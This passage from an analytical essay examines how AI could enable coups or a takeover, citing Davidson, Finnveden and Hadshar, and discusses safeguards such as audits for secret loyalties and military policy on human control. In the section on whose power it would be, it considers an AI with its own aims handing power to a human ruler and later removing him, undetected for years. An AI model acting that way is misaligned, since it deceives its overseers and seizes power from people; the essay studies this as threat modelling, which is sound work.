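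The ways of seizing power with AI depend on wealth to different degrees. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview summarised by Wiblin (2025), Davidson distinguishes taking over existing armed forces, dismantling democratic checks from elected office, and building a private AI-controlled army. Building a private army most closely resembles what the East India Company did, and it requires factories, materials and enough time before the government notices. The other two require little wealth, because the plotters start with an official position or access to military software and take over forces that taxpayers have already bought. Someone could therefore doubt that companies can turn wealth into armies and still think that AI makes a coup easier.

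AI could make a coup much easier even if it replaces only some of the people whose cooperation the coup needs. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each with an independent 80% chance of cooperating. The chance that all ten cooperate is about 11%. If obedient AI replaces eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent, but the example shows why the first refusals matter.

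AI could also make coups harder. If developers trained military AI to refuse illegal orders, every copy might refuse, even those commanded by officers who would have obeyed them. This would work only if the training was reliable and nobody could secretly change it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures such as audits for secret loyalties and government oversight of AI companies, though they recognise that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards while seizing power.

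#### Whose power it would be

The leader of a coup, like a government that directs its own AI, supplies the aim and coordinates the AI's copies, so premises 4 and 5 matter much less than when AI takes power for itself. The leader may also start with legal authority, which an AI would have to borrow or fake.

The two dangers are still connected. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the leader of a coup has to trust the AI, because most people would oppose the plan and so can't be asked to supervise it. An AI with aims of its own would then have an excellent opportunity to pursue them. The commenter infers that if the AI hands power to the leader anyway, its developers probably succeeded in making it do what they wanted. Another participant doubts this, because an AI might keep a human ruler for a while, for example to deal with foreign governments, and remove him later. Outsiders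 might not be able to tell the two cases apart for years.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the United States first, or whichever country led in AI. The new ruler would control that country's economy, armed forces and nuclear weapons. A coup would therefore solve the problem of turning wealth into force within one country, but other nuclear states could still deter the new ruler.

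### Who commands armed force now

Armed forces already use AI widely, but mostly in ways that leave people in command. American officers use software that searches images for possible targets. In the war in Ukraine, some drones on both sides can follow a target through the final part of an attack after losing contact with their operators. People still choose the missions and launch, repair and supply the drones.

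Since 2012, American policy has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are statements of policy that a later government could change, and neither protects against a human commander who misuses AI.

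A dispute in early 2026 tested how much power an AI company has over a government that uses its products. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The company could withhold its product and go to court, but it had no armed force of its own, and the government could turn to its competitors.

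That balance could shift if the armed forces came to rely on a single supplier whose AI they couldn't replace. To judge how near this is, it would help to know how many people would have to refuse to carry out an order for it to fail, and whether that number is falling. The number of AI systems an army has bought is a poor guide.
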